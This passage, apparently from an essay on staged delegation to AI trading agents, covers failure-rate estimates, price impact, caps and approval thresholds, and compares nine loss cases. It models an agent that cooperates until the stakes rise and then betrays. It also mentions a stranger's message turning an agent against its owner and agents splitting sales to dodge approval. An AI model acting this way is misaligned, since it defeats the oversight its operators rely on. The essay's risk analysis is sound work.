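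Suppose each of an agent's trades has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trades in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three", which Cook (2010) applies to proofreading in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. After 20 pages without a typo, the share of pages with typos could still be as high as 15 per cent. After 200 such pages, it could be as high as 1.5 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

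After 100 clean trades, a failure rate of 3 per cent remains possible. If the operator then allows 100 trades of up to $5,000 each, and a failed trade loses the full amount, the expected loss at that rate is 100 × 0.03 × $5,000 = $15,000. To reduce this to $1,500, the operator needs 1,000 clean trades. The average vault in DX Terminal Pro made about 86 trades in 21 days, and at that pace 1,000 trades would take eight months.

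Stopping the agent after its first failure also limits losses, and does not require a longer track record. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, the agent would have a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 100 trades, but it could lose only $5,000 before the operator stopped it. The expected loss would fall from $15,000 to about $4,800, provided the operator notices the failure before the next trade.

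The $15,000 is a cautious figure, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn against using the upper limit as the best estimate in further calculations. Their example is a newborn girl who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper limit as the false-positive rate made the danger look smaller, because it gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3 per cent using an estimate based on expert knowledge of the test.

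Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from a range of plausible failure rates and update it with the record. The choice of starting point matters a lot when there have been no failures. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is considered equally likely at first, the average estimate after 100 clean trades is about 1 per cent, and the expected loss in the example is $4,900. Another standard starting point, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 per cent, halves both numbers. An operator who knows how similar agents have failed has a better basis for the estimate than either of these starting points.

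The rule is also easy to misapply:

- **Trades that fail together.** If a shared price source makes trades succeed or fail in groups of ten, 100 trades amount to only ten trials, and the upper limit is about 26 per cent. The 1,544 vaults that bought FEET in one hour, all with the same model and prompt, were far from 1,544 separate tests.
- **Failures that nobody sees.** If the operator would notice only half of all failures, the upper limit doubles, to 6 per cent after 100 trades that looked clean.
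- **Lucky agents.** An operator who tries 20 agents, each with a true failure rate of 3 per cent, can expect about one of them to complete 100 trades without a failure. Promoting that agent rewards luck.

After a change of model or prompt, the count of clean trades should start again from zero.

### From $500 to $50,000

Even a long record of independent trades says little about trades of another size. In the pool of 10 million tokens and $100,000, the price impact of a single sale costs the seller:

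| Quoted value of the sale | Cost as a share of quoted value | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5% | $2.49 |
| $1,000 | 1% | $9.90 |
| $5,000 | 4.8% | $238 |
| $10,000 | 9.1% | $909 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $16,667 |

The last sale is 100 times as large as the first and costs 6,700 times as much. When a sale is small relative to the pool, doubling its size roughly quadruples its cost in dollars.

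Suppose an agent never checks a pool's depth, and its operator counts a sale as a failure if it loses more than 2 per cent to price impact. In this pool, the agent will pass every test with sales below about $2,040 and fail every test with larger ones. After 100 clean sales of $500, the rule of three puts the failure rate under 3 per cent. That estimate is sound for $500 sales, which are too small to expose the missing depth check, but at $50,000 the failure rate is 100 per cent.

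In *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, Rauch and Watson (1999) model a similar problem in trade, where a firm in a rich country can give a supplier in a poorer one a trial order before committing to a large project. The firm learns more from a trial that closely resembles the large project, but such a trial also costs more. They assume that the investment in the large project is irreversible, which suits crypto transfers well.

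A crypto operator can make the trial more realistic at little cost by having the agent propose full-sized sales that nobody executes, while a program compares each proposal with the pool's quote for that amount. Before any real sale, this would expose an agent that ignores the pool's depth. It wouldn't show how other traders react to a large sale, or whether the token's creator would block one. To learn that, the operator has to increase real trades in small steps. If a $1,000 sale cost 1 per cent, a $2,000 sale should cost about 2 per cent, and a much worse result is a reason to stop.

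### Waiting for the stakes to rise

An attacker who expects the cap to rise has a reason to wait, and so does an agent that pursues aims of its own. The economist Joel Watson has studied this problem among people or firms who begin a relationship with small stakes.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe a game between a principal, who sets the stakes in each period, and an agent, who then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal gives the agent x times the stakes, harms the principal and ends the game. The principal doesn't know x. An agent with a low x gains more by cooperating forever, while one with a high x will eventually betray.

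Let a be the stakes in this period and b the stakes in the next, and let δ be the value today of a dollar in the next period. An agent who cooperates now and betrays in the next period gets a + δbx, and one who betrays now gets ax. The two are equal when

b/a = (1 − 1/x)/δ.

If the stakes grow faster than this, the agent does better by waiting. In the paper's numerical example, δ is about 0.905 and the bad agents have an x between 11.5 and 30. If the stakes grow by more than 6.8 per cent per period, even the most tempted of them prefers to wait. Growth above 1/δ − 1, here 10.5 per cent, makes an agent wait however large x is.

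The same reasoning is an argument against doubling a wallet's cap at each stage. Suppose an attacker has found a message that makes an agent send him its full daily cap, and each week there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator fixes the flaw. He does better on average by waiting whenever the cap will rise by more than 11 per cent in a week. If the cap starts at $500 and doubles weekly, attacking in the first week brings him $500, while waiting until the tenth brings about $99,000 on average. Raising the cap by 10 per cent a week would remove the incentive to wait, but the cap would take 25 weeks to reach $5,000. The operator could also make waiting riskier by looking for flaws more often.

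A slow schedule deters bad agents from waiting to betray only if the operator sticks to it. Hua and Watson give an example in which the stakes will rise so slowly that every bad agent betrays in the first period. Once that period has passed without a betrayal, the principal knows the agent is good and wants to jump to the highest stakes, which the schedule allows only in period 30. But bad agents who foresee the jump will cooperate in the first period and betray after the stakes have jumped. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) finds that good and bad partners separate quickly in the best arrangements. Watson contrasts this with the outcome when partners can renegotiate, which he studies in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999). An operator can make a schedule binding by writing the dates into a contract that nobody can change.

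Experiments with people support part of this theory. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) had university subjects play a two-round game in which each could keep tokens or give a partner three times as many. Pairs earned the most when about 60 per cent of the stakes were in the second round, which made it only one and a half times as large as the first. Players who could choose the split moved towards that figure. The theory behind the experiment predicts that more selfish players cooperate in the first round as it shrinks, so their cooperation is weaker evidence of how they will act in the second. *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* similarly finds that a smaller start gives the agent a stronger reason to build a reputation first. An operator who starts with trades of a few cents may therefore lose almost nothing, but may also learn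 very little about how the agent will handle larger sums.

Watson's assumptions fit a patient attacker, a person such as a fund manager who can take the assets once and disappear, or a token creator who allows small sales and blocks large ones. They fit honest errors badly, because such errors aren't made for gain or timed to when the most money is at stake, as Lobstar Wilde's mistake and Knight's Power Peg loss show. The model also assumes that an agent's type never changes, but a stranger's message can turn a trading agent with a perfect record against its owner in a minute. Betrayal ends the game, so the model doesn't cover a thief who takes a little every day unnoticed.

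For these reasons, protection against large losses has to come mainly from the cap, which limits a loss in the same way whether it comes from an error, a trick or a betrayal. A clean record is mainly evidence about errors that are likely to recur at the same size.

### Nine cases side by side

The table compares the nine cases by their limits. The Hyperliquid row covers the JELLY attack, and the row for trading rules covers Knight.

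| Case | Starting limit | What enlarged authority | Main failure | What stopped the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | Simulated trades first, then sales of at most $500 for thin tokens | The founder could bypass the sales rules | He sold donated tokens in what he called an emergency | No limit did; the project eventually closed |
| Truth Terminal | The bot could only propose | Nothing; people kept the keys | A fortune on paper that was hard to sell | Human control prevented transfers by the bot, but prices still fell |
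| Lobstar Wilde | A $50,000 balance and no cap | Strangers' gifts and trading fees | It sent away its whole holding of a token | It had no more of that token to send |
| Bankr and Grok | A block on orders from Grok | A rewrite that left out the block | Bankr's agent obeyed a stranger's words | Nothing at the time; the attacker later returned about 80% |
| DX Terminal Pro | No withdrawals, and a maximum size per trade | Owners' settings; for new tokens, the passage of time | Many small trades added up | No combined cap; the trial ended after 21 days |
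| Hyperliquid | The vault's own rules, backed by all its money | Liquidations that the vault had to accept | A large short position in a thin token | A vote to close the market at a chosen price |
| FTX estate | $50 million a week | The end of the first period; beyond that, creditors or the court | A steep discount on locked SOL | No runaway loss occurred; outsiders controlled further increases |
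| Agent wallets | From no cap to 100 USDC a month | The owner, or anyone who can read the emailed code | Caps that miss other tokens and old allowances | The company can refuse new requests |
| Trading rules | A $2 million account limit that blocked nothing | Old code on one server | Over 4 million unwanted trades | Staff, after 45 minutes |

In these cases, authority grew through gifts, software changes and the passage of time, or because someone had power outside the limits. No published account describes anyone raising a limit because an agent or manager had met a stated standard. The cases therefore show how limits fail, but they don't test full staged authority, in which an agent or manager builds a record, meets a threshold and is then given more authority.

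The four sudden losses, at Lobstar Wilde, Grok's wallet, Hyperliquid and Knight, had different causes, but no preset limit stopped any of them. Hyperliquid's later Fartcoin loss comes closest to an exception, because an automatic safeguard started closing positions.

The cases differ in whether c or d was too large. A faster response would not have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens or Grok's, since each loss happened in a single transfer. Knight's loss came from many small trades over 45 minutes, so a faster response would have reduced it. In DX Terminal Pro, the cap applied to each vault but not to all of them together.

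A cap limits what an agent can do with a treasury, but it doesn't stop the assets that stay there from losing value, and c·d doesn't include those losses. Truth Terminal, for example, couldn't lose money by trading, but people used part of the proceeds from its Fartcoin to buy GOAT, which lost about 75 per cent of its value within nine months.

These nine cases can't show how often caps work, because failures attract reporters, lawyers and researchers, while an agent that stops at its $500 limit rarely makes the news.

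### Why delegate at all?

Gradual delegation spares the owner from having to approve every trade. Approving hundreds of small trades a day is slow and soon becomes careless, whereas a hard cap is enforced just as strictly however many trades there are. With a cap of $500 in any 24 hours and a daily check, the owner of a $50,000 treasury risks 1 per cent of it between checks.

Small caps on sale size also suit thinly traded tokens. Large sales into their pools are wasteful anyway, so an agent that sells $500 at a time loses little by not being allowed to sell $50,000, and it may never need the higher stages of authority.

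People aren't always safer than agents. A person made the most controversial sales of ai16z's donated tokens, and staff at Knight Capital worsened its trading failure while trying to fix it. Small real trades also reveal faults that don't appear in a simulation, such as tokens that can't be sold or an agent that misreads its own balance.

Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that delegation is valuable when it saves more in searching, paying and record-keeping than it adds in checking the agent. The aim should therefore be to widen the range of actions that an owner can safely delegate, not to maximise the agent's freedom, an approach Gong calls "bounded autonomy". UK financial firms already work in a similar way. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Gong cites, 55 per cent of the AI uses that firms reported involved some automated decision-making,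 but only a small share were fully autonomous.

### Trades with no record behind them

Human approval is most justified for trades unlike any the agent has made before. Because it has no record of such trades, the rule of three gives no useful limit on their failure rate. An agent that has sold 1,000 small lots without a problem may still have no record in private sales, new blockchains or token replacements.

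Large trades pose a similar difficulty, because an agent makes too few of them to build a record. On the same cautious assumptions, an operator who wants to keep the expected loss over the next 100 trades at $1,500 needs 100 clean trades for a cap of $500, but 10,000 for a cap of $50,000. An average DX Terminal Pro vault would take almost seven years to make 10,000 trades, and each one would also have to be large enough to count as evidence.

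Approving only the large trades takes little time. If an agent makes 294 trades of $100 and six of $20,000 in a day, the six account for 80 per cent of the money. A person can review those six in half an hour, at five minutes each, while glancing at all 300 for 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes. An attacker who waits until the agent handles larger sums then has to deceive a person as well as the agent.

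Human approval can also fail. The person may be asleep when a price crashes, may read the same false post that misled the agent, or may profit from the decision, as Ayrey could from Truth Terminal's posts. An agent can also avoid the approval threshold, even unintentionally, by splitting a large sale into small ones. The threshold should therefore apply to the total sold of each token over several days. It should also depend on both the dollar value of the sales and the size of the token's pool. In the example pool, a rule requiring approval once price impact passes 2 per cent would apply to sales above about $2,040. In a pool 100 times as deep, the agent could sell $204,000 before needing approval, so the operator would still need the dollar limit.
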